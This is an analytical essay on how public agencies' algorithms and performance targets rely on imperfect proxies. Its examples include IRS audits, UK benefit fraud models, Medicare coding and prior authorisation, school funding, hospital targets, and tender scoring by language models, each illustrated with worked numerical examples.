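Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, even when both had underreported similar amounts of tax. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS conducts almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Ordinary audits don't allow this comparison because they don't reveal the true liability of taxpayers whom the IRS never audits. The researchers sorted claimants into ten groups by the amount of tax they had underreported and found the disparity in every group.

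They then simulated different ways to select claimants. The IRS has publicly said that the model in its main programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, meaning credits that the government pays even to people who owe no income tax. The researchers' own model selected Black claimants at higher rates than others when it was aimed at overclaimed credits, but at lower rates when it was aimed at total underreported tax.

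Separating two kinds of error explains the reversal. Suppose one claimant hides $40,000 of business income, which saves her $8,000 in tax and gets her a $1,500 credit. Another reports his income correctly but gets a $3,500 credit by claiming a child who doesn't meet the legal tests. A model aimed at credits ranks the second claimant higher ($3,500 against $1,500), while a model aimed at total underreporting ranks the first higher ($9,500 against $3,500). In the random audits, the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black, while Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

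The target variable was only one cause of the actual disparity, which was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would produce. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the data available to the IRS, such as records that suggest who has custody of a child, predict eligibility less well for some groups than for others. They found suggestive evidence that a modified model could narrow the gap and still detect nearly as much overclaimed credit. Because the real model is confidential, this part of the study is less certain than the audit rates.

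In the simulation, switching the target to total underreported tax uncovered more noncompliance with the same number of audits. The audits covered business income and deductions more often and claims for children less often. However, each audit cost more, which is the IRS's strongest objection to the switch. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the agency has often complained that it lacks the resources to pursue people with complicated returns. In recent years, the IRS has conducted about 70 percent of its audits by post, with an official asking for documents on one or two points. Hidden business income is harder to investigate this way.

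Comparing equal numbers of audits can make the more expensive type look better than it would under a fixed budget. Suppose a postal audit costs $150 and finds $3,000, while an in-person audit costs $1,500 and finds $9,000. If the agency does 1,000 audits, it finds three times as much in person as by post. If it instead has $1.5 million to spend, it can find $30 million by post or $9 million in person. Real costs and yields may be much closer than in this example, and the agency could also ask for a larger budget if in-person audits more than pay for themselves.

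The yield of a postal audit is also a doubtful measure. The IRS generally disallows a claim when the taxpayer doesn't answer in time. Some people who don't answer were entitled to the money but didn't understand the letter or couldn't find the right papers, and Elzayn and colleagues note that low-income households face more of these obstacles. Their refunds usually stay frozen in the meantime. An agency that counts every disallowed claim as a detected error will therefore overstate what postal audits achieve, especially for people who have trouble replying.

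### Past errors as the target variable

The American researchers avoided a problem that affects most fraud-detection models because they used random audits. An agency usually knows which claims were wrong only among those it has already examined. A model trained on those records predicts the errors officials detect, not all errors, so its predictions partly reflect which claims officials chose to examine in the past.

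Suppose two groups each make 10,000 benefit claims, and 10 percent of the claims in each group are wrong. Officials review a random 20 percent of the first group's claims and a random 5 percent of the second's, and find 200 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that treats every unreviewed claim as correct will estimate error rates of 2 percent and 0.5 percent. If officials assign reviewers in proportion to these estimates, the first group will get four times as many, and the next round of records will appear to confirm the difference. Training only on reviewed claims solves the problem in this example. But if officials had reviewed the second group's claims only after a strong tip-off, a model trained this way would overestimate that group's error rate.

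The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has been building such models for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. Tech Monitor's report on a hearing of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee describes a system that looks for fraud using details from historical cases. Committee members worried that past claims and fraud referrals would bias the results. Neil Couling, the senior official in charge, shared the concern and said that the department started with small numbers to check for bias. A member of staff makes every decision, and staff see false positives as well as cases that the model flags as suspicious. Couling wouldn't disclose the models, so outsiders can't tell how the department handles claims that nobody reviewed.

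The DWP does take a random sample of Universal Credit claims each year to estimate its losses. Couling put the sample size at about 3,000 cases, far fewer than the 72,000 audits in the American study. The DWP's sample may be large enough to estimate an overall error rate, but it is small for building a model that has to recognise many different kinds of error.

Random samples also allow a simple test of whether targeting works. At the same hearing, the MP Jonathan Djanogly observed that the department's targeted reviews were finding errors in 30 percent of claims, the same as random sampling, and asked why it was spending the money. Couling replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. The comparison was fair, but targeting might still be useful at equal hit rates if it found larger errors. The reviews were also at an early stage.

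An official told the committee on 4 December 2025 that the department had new funding to continue targeted reviews for another year and extend them to pension credit, according to UK Parliament's record of the hearing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review. The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the test would operate under existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. Some of the selection criteria remain secret to stop people from using them to exploit the benefit system.

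The department credits targeted reviews with £1.7 billion in savings. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the test, only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error, which means that about four in five reviewed claimants had been paid correctly. The 21 percent should not be compared directly with the earlier 30 percent, because the two figures may count different errors. To judge the new model, the department would need to compare the model's hit rate with that of a random sample reviewed over the same months using the same definition of an error.

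The effect of an older model is hard to establish from published figures. Since 2021 the DWP has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just applied. In a letter to the committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's then permanent secretary wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is less than £720 a request. By comparison, the National Audit Office had reported around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, before the department tightened its controls.

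Even the £5 million depends on staff having been right to reject the requests. The department does not randomly check advances to measure how many are fraudulent, so it infers the total from its wider fraud statistics. Schofield used this method to estimate losses of £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap too much to establish a fall between those two years, although both lie below the earlier estimate. He credited most of the improvement to other controls. Tech Monitor reports that the department planned to invest £70 million in advanced analytics over two years and expected to save about £1.6 billion by 2031. The results from this one model are small compared with those expected savings.

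Evidence of bias in these systems is also incomplete. The Independent reports that a DWP model for detecting fraud had shown bias by age and other factors, and the Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A higher rate of flags doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate, because the rate of errors in claims may differ between groups. A stronger test, adapted from the hospital study, is whether reviewers find errors equally often in each group among claimants with the same score. Even this test fails if reviewers search some people's files more thoroughly than others'.

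Records of past errors can also be wrong. Wired-GOV's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a summary of a 2026 Public Accounts Committee report, says that the Department for Work and Pensions, whose own guidance was flawed, incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance. A model trained on those records would learn to flag people who resembled correctly paid carers, and it would score well on any test that used the same records.

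Finally, the department has to decide which errors count. The committee's figures for 2024–25 include £9.5 billion in overpayments, £1.2 billion that officials underpaid by mistake, and about £3.7 billion that people missed out on because they hadn't reported a change in their circumstances. Many in the last group are disabled people whose condition has worsened. Tech Monitor describes the targeted reviews as a search for both overpayments and underpayments, but the department has told MPs that its goal is to cut overpayments to 2.8 percent of spending by 2028–29. If its models came to predict only overpayments, they would not be designed to identify people who are owed money.

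### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Funding formulas also rely on records that somebody had a reason to create. In the hospital study, cost was the flawed proxy and recorded illnesses were the better measure, but in Medicare Advantage recorded illnesses are themselves the proxy. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member to cover that member's care.

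A flat payment would encourage insurers to avoid people with expensive illnesses. Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this by paying more for members who are likely to cost more. In outline, the formula works as follows:

1. Statisticians use past spending to estimate how much each characteristic adds to a person's expected cost. They express the result as a weight, where 1.0 is the cost of an average beneficiary.
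2. Doctors and hospitals record a member's diagnoses as codes, and the insurer submits them.
3. The formula adds up the weights for the member's age, sex and eligible diagnoses from the previous year to get a risk score.
4. The government multiplies the risk score by a base amount to get the monthly payment.

If the base payment is $1,100 a month and a member's age and sex give her a risk score of 0.50, the insurer receives $550 a month for her. If the insurer submits a diagnosis with a weight of 0.30, her score rises to 0.80 and the payment rises to $880. The insurer then receives an extra $330 a month, or $3,960 a year, even if her health has not changed.

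The insurer can benefit without inventing an illness. Suppose the weight of 0.30 came from patients whose doctors had noticed a kidney problem during ordinary treatment, and who cost $3,960 a year more than similar people without it. An insurer then screens its members and finds 100 mild cases that cost only $500 a year more to treat. It receives an extra $396,000 a year and spends an extra $50,000. Every diagnosis is true, so an audit that checked each code against a medical record would find no fault. But the code no longer predicts the same extra cost as it did when the statisticians set the weight, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

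An insurer could reasonably reply that ordinary Medicare records too few illnesses. Doctors who are paid by the government for each service have less reason to list every chronic condition, so a higher score in a private plan may partly correct for missing diagnoses. Looking for diagnoses can also improve care. If the insurer finds kidney disease early and treats it, the patient benefits from the extra payment, and the search wouldn't count as gaming.

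The care members receive after a diagnosis can help distinguish the two explanations. If the extra codes represent real and previously neglected illness, members should receive tests, prescriptions or appointments for it. If a code appears once, on a form that the insurer's own staff filled in, and no treatment follows, it more likely served to raise the payment. Comparing total scores can't distinguish the two explanations, only measure the money at stake. If two insurers have equally healthy members but one records an average score of 1.15 and the other 1.00, the first receives $1,980 more per member each year, or almost $2 billion for a million members.

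A uniform cut in payments only partly solves the problem. If the government reduces every score by 7 percent, the insurer with a recorded average of 1.15 still gets about 7 percent too much, and the insurer that recorded its members accurately gets 7 percent too little. The second insurer then has to record more diagnoses to receive the correct amount. Basing payments less on diagnoses and more on facts that insurers can't influence, such as age, would reduce the opportunity to raise scores by recording more diagnoses, but would bring back some of the incentive to avoid sick people.

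### Errors in population counts

A funding formula can send money to the wrong place even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. The US federal government gives extra money to school districts with many poor children, and divides much of it according to census estimates of child poverty. The intended outcome is better teaching for disadvantaged pupils, and the proxy is the estimated number of poor children in each district. This estimate contains errors even if everyone answers honestly.

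These errors are largest in small places. In a simple random sample from an area where 20 percent of children are poor, an estimate based on 10,000 children has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. An estimate based on 100 children has a standard error of 4 points, so a figure of 16 or 24 percent would not be unusual. Official estimates use more elaborate methods that draw on tax and other records, but they too have less data for small districts.

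Thresholds magnify the errors. In an invented example, a formula pays a district $1,500 for each poor child, and $300 more for each if poor children make up more than 15 percent of all children. A district with 2,000 children, of whom 310 are poor, has a poverty rate of 15.5 percent and should receive $558,000. If the estimate misses 20 of the poor children, the estimated rate is 14.5 percent and the district receives $435,000. A 6 percent undercount therefore reduces its grant by 22 percent.

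A researcher can study this in a real programme by rerunning the formula many times, each time adding errors of a realistic size to the counts, and recording how far each district's grant moves. This again uses the method of recomputed decisions, but changes the input data instead of the target variable. The researcher can also use it to compare remedies. Averaging the counts over several years reduces the random part of the error, though it delays help to a district where poverty is rising. Phasing in the extra $300 between 14 and 16 percent would remove the sudden loss at the threshold.

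Neither remedy helps much when the count misses the same people every time. Families who move often, share a home with relatives or avoid officials may be missing from one census after another, and their districts then lose money each year. Rerunning the formula reveals this loss only if the researcher knows about the undercount and includes it in the simulated errors. Even a perfect count would not show whether a poor child in an expensive city needs the same amount of money as one in a cheap rural area, or whether the district spends the money on teaching that helps either child.

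### When the better measure is another proxy

Every comparison of this kind depends on the accuracy of the measure that the researchers trust. The count of chronic conditions in the hospital study measures health better than spending does, but it includes a condition only after a doctor has recorded it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, even though they were sicker. Doctors may therefore have missed more of the Black patients' illnesses, in which case the true gap was wider than the one reported.

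Uneven recording of illness can hide or even reverse a real difference between groups. Suppose that, among people with the same score, one group has 5 conditions on average and another has 4. If doctors record 90 percent of conditions in both groups, the recorded averages are 4.5 and 3.6, and the gap is still obvious. If they record 80 percent in the first group and 95 percent in the second, the averages are 4.0 and 3.8. If they record only 75 percent in the first group, its average falls to 3.75 and it appears slightly healthier than the second. A study that finds no gap in recorded illness therefore can't rule out a gap in real illness, particularly if the same obstacles reduce both the proxy and the measure used to check it.

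Researchers can reduce the risk by using several measures that have errors for different reasons. The laboratory results in the hospital study help because a blood test for diabetes doesn't depend on a doctor's decision to enter a diagnosis, though someone still has to order the test. The random tax audits have a similar advantage because the IRS doesn't choose those taxpayers based on suspicion. But examiners still record only what they can prove, so both ordinary and random audits would miss cash income that leaves no trace.

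Recomputing decisions with a different target variable shows who would be on the list but, as with the jobseekers ranked by risk, not who would gain from being there. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from the programme. A trial can measure the gain directly. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advice based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

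The simulations also assume that people wouldn't change their behavior. If the IRS began to concentrate on hidden business income, some taxpayers would report more of it and others would hide it better, and the IRS couldn't tell from its old random audits which response was more common. Similarly, if hospitals learned that an extra diagnosis of a chronic condition could get a patient a nurse, they would have the same reason as Medicare's insurers to look for more diagnoses.

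## Before-and-after studies of performance targets

The hospital and tax studies could show for which people a proxy is inaccurate, but not what happens when a government starts to reward or punish people based on the proxy. Staff may work faster, neglect something else or change the records. To tell these responses apart, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the target.

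Comparing the years before and after is rarely enough to show a policy's effect, because other things change too. Liu and colleagues report that New Jersey voted in 2017 to replace judges' discretion over pretrial release with an algorithm's assessment of each defendant, and that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 percent. They warn that such successes are hard to separate from a wider movement for prosecutorial reform.

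### How researchers estimate the effect of a target

The usual remedy is a comparison group. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers take the change in places with the target and subtract the change in places without it:

$$\text{effect} = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

$T$ is the average outcome where the target applies, $C$ is the average elsewhere, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the target starts. If waits fall from 150 to 120 minutes under the target and from 150 to 140 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a cut of 20 minutes. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the target. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

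If a target applies everywhere at once, researchers may still be able to estimate its effect by looking at cases near its threshold. Waiting times normally follow a fairly smooth curve. If many cases fall just inside a four-hour limit and few just outside it, a pattern called bunching, researchers can fit a curve to the waits further from the limit and estimate how many cases the target moved.

A regression discontinuity study also uses a threshold, but here the threshold decides who gets help. People just above and just below the cut-off score are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the help. Bunching would be a problem in such a study because, if a teacher could nudge favoured pupils' scores across the cut-off, the two groups would no longer be alike.

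None of these methods can correct distorted records. Hood and Piotrowska explain in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that once officials gain from reporting a higher or lower figure, any reported change mixes a real change with a change in reporting. The safest outcomes to study are therefore those, such as deaths, that the people subject to the target don't record themselves.

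### Waiting times in English emergency care

In the early 2000s, the British government set waiting-time targets for the National Health Service in England. Ambulance crews had eight minutes to reach most life-threatening emergencies, and emergency departments had four hours to admit, discharge or transfer most patients. The intended outcome was prompt care that improved patients' health.

Both targets were pass-or-fail. An ambulance that arrives after nine minutes fails the target as badly as one that arrives after 20, so a manager who cares only about the target has no reason to hurry once the eight minutes are up. Small changes to an ambulance service's records could also help it meet the target, such as starting the clock a little later or classifying a borderline call as less urgent. Hood and Piotrowska cite research in which hospitals blurred the distinction between admission to the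 emergency room and the start of treatment. They take their definition of gaming, "hitting the target and missing the point", from earlier work by Gwyn Bevan and Hood.

A bunching study can measure how many patients the four-hour limit affected. Suppose the smooth curve predicts that 100 patients would leave a department in the last ten minutes before the limit and 270 in the hour after it, but the records show 250 and 120. The target has apparently moved 150 recorded departures from after the limit to before it. The spike would be the same size whether doctors treated these patients sooner, doctors sent them to a ward before their test results came back, or a clerk entered false times.

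Researchers need other evidence to choose between the explanations. If patients got faster treatment, their blood tests and scans should also happen earlier. If doctors sent people to wards to end the recorded wait, admissions should rise, especially those that last only a few hours. If staff recorded false times, the rest of the patient's record should be unchanged. Some effects also don't appear in a spike. When staff rush to finish with patients at three hours and 50 minutes, someone who would otherwise have left after two hours may wait longer but still leave well before the limit.

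The measures used to detect gaming can themselves be poor proxies. Hood and Piotrowska give an example from public finance, where researchers have treated unexplained gaps between a country's deficits and the growth of its debt as a sign of creative accounting. The British gap widened sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, mostly because the government was openly buying shares in failing banks.

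Some later studies of the English targets report shorter waits, and some also report lower mortality. The mortality result is more important because a hospital can't reduce deaths by altering recorded waiting times. It is also plausible, since delay can directly harm seriously ill patients. A department can therefore have a suspicious spike in recorded waits at four hours and still give better care than it did without the target. The multitask model predicts that effort will shift towards what the target measures, but the net effect on patients depends on how the benefit of faster care compares with the harm from whatever staff neglect.

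Dispatchers, nurses and managers decided how to respond to these targets, and software mainly tracked the time. The results are evidence about incentives, but they don't show whether a program that scheduled patients to meet the limit would do better or worse.

### Hospital readmissions in the United States

Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has reduced Medicare payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. Medicare counts unplanned returns within 30 days of discharge for certain conditions, including heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. It compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients of the same age and recorded health:

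$$\text{excess ratio} = \frac{\text{adjusted readmissions}}{\text{expected readmissions}}$$

A hospital with a readmission ratio above 1 can lose up to 3 percent of its base payment for every Medicare admission, including admissions for conditions the ratio doesn't cover. The idea is that a readmission often means the first stay went badly or nobody arranged proper care at home.

Readmissions fell after Congress passed the law, but researchers attribute part of the apparent fall to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. The expected number of readmissions depends on recorded illness, so hospitals, like Medicare Advantage insurers, have an incentive to record more of it. Suppose 220 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are readmitted and the expected number, based on all 1,000 patients' recorded diagnoses, is 200. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.10. If the hospital then lists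 more of each patient's existing illnesses and the expected number rises to 215, the ratio drops to 1.02. With a national readmission rate of 20 percent, the hospital's adjusted rate falls from 22 to 20.5 percent, although the same number of patients were readmitted.

Some of this extra coding probably came from a new electronic format, introduced at around the same time, that let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. Recorded illness could therefore rise even at hospitals with nothing to gain. Chance also makes the programme look more effective than it is, because a hospital that does unusually badly one year will tend to do better the next, whether or not it pays a penalty.

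Critics fear that hospitals avoided readmitting patients who needed it, and they point to deaths among heart-failure patients. Defenders answer that the trend in those deaths began before the penalties. This dispute over mortality is harder to settle because nearly all ordinary hospitals joined the programme at the same time, so researchers have to use imperfect comparisons, such as conditions that carried no penalty.

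A change in who gets admitted can also raise a hospital's death rate without harming anyone. Suppose a hospital admits 800 severely ill patients, 12 percent of whom die, and 200 milder cases, 2 percent of whom die. Its death rate is 10 percent. If doctors start treating the milder cases safely at home, the rate among admitted patients rises to 12 percent even though no more people die. A study that follows everyone with the condition, admitted or not, avoids this problem, but the records of people treated outside hospital are often less complete.

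As in England, people made the important decisions. A formula calculated the penalty, but doctors decided whom to admit and hospital staff decided what to record. The studies support a smaller fall in readmissions than the headline figures, and the effect on deaths remains uncertain.

### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Since 2012 Wisconsin's education department has run the Dropout Early Warning System, software that predicts how likely each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. Its models use more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, such as test scores, family income and school size. People have to act on the predictions, and counsellors mostly use them to decide which new ninth-graders need attention first.

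Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth-graders until their graduation results were known. The system sorted them well. Nearly 97 percent of the students it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. In a random pair of one graduate and one non-graduate, the graduate has the better score about 80 percent of the time.

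The scores understated everybody's chance of graduating, which does little harm if a school uses them only to rank pupils. But they understated it more for White pupils. In groups of pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.60. Both scores would normally lead to a high-risk label, but a school that worked through its list from the lowest score upwards would reach the White pupils first.

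To find out whether the labels helped anyone graduate, Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-offs between them. The system adds and subtracts a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, from each score. A pupil is high-risk if the whole range lies below 0.785, low-risk if it lies above, and moderate-risk otherwise. For most pupils, the line between high and moderate therefore falls at a score of about 0.755. A pupil at 0.754 and one at 0.756 have almost the same prospects, but the state recommends immediate action only for the first. The effect of the label at the cut-off is

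$$\tau = E[\,Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid s = c\,]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the pupil graduates on time and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the score and $c$ is the cut-off.

The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of this line, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 11.6. A 4.8-point gain would be roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate for moving from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points, and its interval also includes zero.

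The study was too small to distinguish a useful effect from none, so it does not prove that the system failed. With about twice as many pupils near the cut-off, the confidence interval around an estimate of the same size would have just excluded zero. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils with very low scores, who may gain more or less than those near the cut-off, and none about what schools would have done with no system at all. Two earlier randomised trials, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise, compared schools with and without a warning system. The larger one, in 73 schools, found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

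Wisconsin's accuracy figures were therefore a poor guide to how much the system helped. They could also have misled the state about what kind of system to build. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then tested both on some 40,000 pupils. Among the 11 percent of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 61 percent graduated in the full model's group and 68 percent in the school-based model's group. The full model was more accurate, identifying roughly 300 more future non-graduates in a group of about 4,400 pupils.

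Whether those 300 matter depends on how tutoring helps. If it raises every selected pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces about 220 extra graduates with either model. Perdomo and colleagues make this assumption and conclude that the school-based model would do just as well. If tutoring instead prevents one dropout in eight, it produces about 215 extra graduates with the full model and about 176 with the school-based one. The study doesn't measure how the benefit changes with risk, so it is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth.

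The school-based model would miss struggling pupils in good schools, but it would point the state towards remedies that a list of names wouldn't, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

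### Paying vendors from averted spending

A newer American programme ties payment directly to the results of automated review. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors itself, has rarely asked them to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, changed this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

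Six technology companies, one in each state, use AI to help review requests. Doctors can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The argument for automation is that it makes reviews faster. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private Medicare plans with similar technology could approve clear-cut requests almost instantly.

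The companies earn their money from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request starts from a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends on a visit involving that treatment. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. For a claim that a company refuses after treatment, the calculation starts from the amount Medicare would have paid. If the benchmark were $1,000 and the company received 10 percent of it after the adjustments, it would earn $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, also had savings targets, but WISeR ties a private firm's income to individual refusals.

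The intended outcome is less unnecessary care, with no loss of care that patients need. Averted spending is a rough proxy for this, because an unnecessary injection and a necessary one cost the same. The benchmark is also only an estimate of the savings. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that didn't take place. The benchmark also doesn't subtract the cost of any treatment the patient gets instead. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) describes a retired woman with arthritis who was worried about the programme and was having her shoulder replaced earlier than she had expected. One patient proves little, but such surgery would cost Medicare money that a benchmark for injections leaves out.

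CMS has built in several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The company loses its payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the claim succeeds on appeal, and it pays to process every resubmission. These rules give it a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions, and can cut payments or remove a company for inaccurate or late work. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90 percent of them approved can become exempt from review.

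Much of this protection depends on doctors persisting after a refusal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors resubmit 60 of them and win, the company earns nothing on those, but it keeps the payments for the 40 patients whose doctors gave up, unless a CMS audit catches the mistake. A company may also refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete, so some patients refused for this reason may well qualify for the treatment. CMS promises a single payment per patient for each service, but its guide treats a request made 120 days or more after the original decision as new for payment purposes, which seems to allow another payment.

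The first independent results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, using a difference-in-differences analysis of the two years before the launch and the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to other states, and the other listed services by 19.5 percent. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* adds that there was no real drop in treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did. A general decline in medical care in those states would probably have reduced these treatments too.

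The study gives good evidence that the programme reduced the use of these services, but Neprash said that researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Some of that care may only have been delayed. The fall in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, which is consistent with a difficult launch, although the fall in the other services barely changed. According to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, replies to the University of Washington's medical system were taking 15 to 20 days in April instead of three, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for injections. Cantwell is a critic of the programme, but the figures came from the hospital system.

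Patients who cross state lines could also distort the comparison. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, an Oklahoma rancher said he might go to Kansas for future injections. If many people did so, treatment would fall in Oklahoma and rise in a comparison state, and the study would count each patient's move twice in the difference between the states.

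A fall in the number of treatments also does not measure how much money Medicare saved. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that skin substitutes made up 83 percent of Medicare's spending on the listed services in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A large drop in spinal injections would therefore save far less than a modest drop in skin substitutes.

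Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that officials in Texas estimated that the reviewers approved only 62 percent of requests at the first attempt. The remaining 38 percent could include unjustified treatment, missing documents and errors. CMS intervened when the companies performed badly. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems. The complaints in those records concern delays, technical failures and poor communication, which are easier for an agency to detect than a wrong refusal that nobody challenges.

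The study also can't isolate the effect of AI. The six states simultaneously acquired an approval requirement, private reviewers with a financial interest in refusals, and automated tools, while the comparison states had none of these. An approval requirement run entirely by people might have reduced treatment just as much. CMS could measure the software's effect by randomly assigning similar requests to clinicians who see its assessment or clinicians who don't, with the same payment rule for both.

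Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off* reports that CMS plans to look beyond service use and monitor alternative procedures, adverse events, hospital stays and deaths among the patients affected. No evaluation of those outcomes, or of Medicare's net savings, appears to have been published as of November 2026.

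## Tests and records of automated scoring of bids, grants and contracts

An agency that buys a service or funds a project has to choose before it can see the results, so it scores what applicants promise. In a tender, points for price and quality are proxies for the intended outcome, which is good work at a fair cost.

### Scoring a tender

The agency publishes what it wants to buy, the award criteria and the points available for each criterion. Officials reject bids that don't meet basic requirements, such as proof of insurance, and evaluators score the rest. A staffing plan that earns 4 out of 5 on a criterion worth 20 points gets 16 points. A formula then converts each price into points, and the bid with the highest total usually wins.

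One common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks and every other bid a proportion of them. If price is worth 60 points and quality up to 40, then

$$\text{price points} = 60 \times \frac{\text{lowest price}}{\text{price of this bid}}$$

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total if only A and B bid | Total if all three bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 26 | 86 | 74 |
| B | 125 | 37 | 85 | 75.4 |
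| C | 80 | 5 | – | 65 |

With only A and B bidding, A wins by one point because it leads by 12 points on price and trails by 11 on quality. A third bidder, C, then enters with a low price and very poor quality. C comes last, but B now beats A, although neither has changed its bid. C's low price reduces A's and B's price points by the same proportion, so A's lead on price shrinks to 9.6 points while B's lead on quality stays at 11. Any losing third bid priced below about 91.7 would have the same effect.

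B's bid is 25 higher than A's. When only A and B bid, the formula gives A 12 points for that difference, so each quality point is worth about 2.08. B's 11 extra quality points are then worth 22.9, less than the difference in price. C's bid raises the value of a quality point to about 2.60, although the agency has not decided to value quality more highly. The ranking reverses because B's extra points are now worth 28.6, more than the difference in price.

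A program would do this arithmetic correctly. B could also arrange for a friendly firm to submit C, which would be adversarial divergence. A minimum quality mark of 15 would exclude C before the program identified the lowest price, and A would win. But if C's quality mark were exactly 15, C would pass with a score of 75 and B would still win. A reference price fixed in advance would stop one bid from affecting the others' points, but a reference of 100 favours A and a reference of 80 favours B. The agency has to decide what quality is worth, and it is better to do so before the bids arrive.

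### Language models as markers

A formula can calculate the points for price, but someone has to read the bids to award points for quality. A large language model can do this quickly, but small variations in its marks can decide a close contest. If its mark for each bid varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, bid A's one-point lead over bid B will disappear in about 36 percent of runs. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces this to about 4 percent, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as 2 extra points for longer bids.

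Researchers look for such preferences by changing one feature of a text and keeping its substance. They can pad an answer without adding facts, swap the order in which the model sees two answers, or rewrite an answer in a different style. Tests on chatbot answers have found that all three changes can affect the marks. The size and direction of the effect vary with the model and its instructions, so an agency that replaces its model should repeat the tests.

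The effect of order is the easiest problem to fix, because the agency can run each comparison in both orders and send any pair with conflicting results to a person. Word limits reduce the advantage of length. Style is harder to correct for, even for human evaluators, because clear writing is sometimes part of what the agency wants and sometimes only a sign that a bidder hired a good writer. Some applicants may also try to sway an automated grader with text unrelated to the merits of their proposal.

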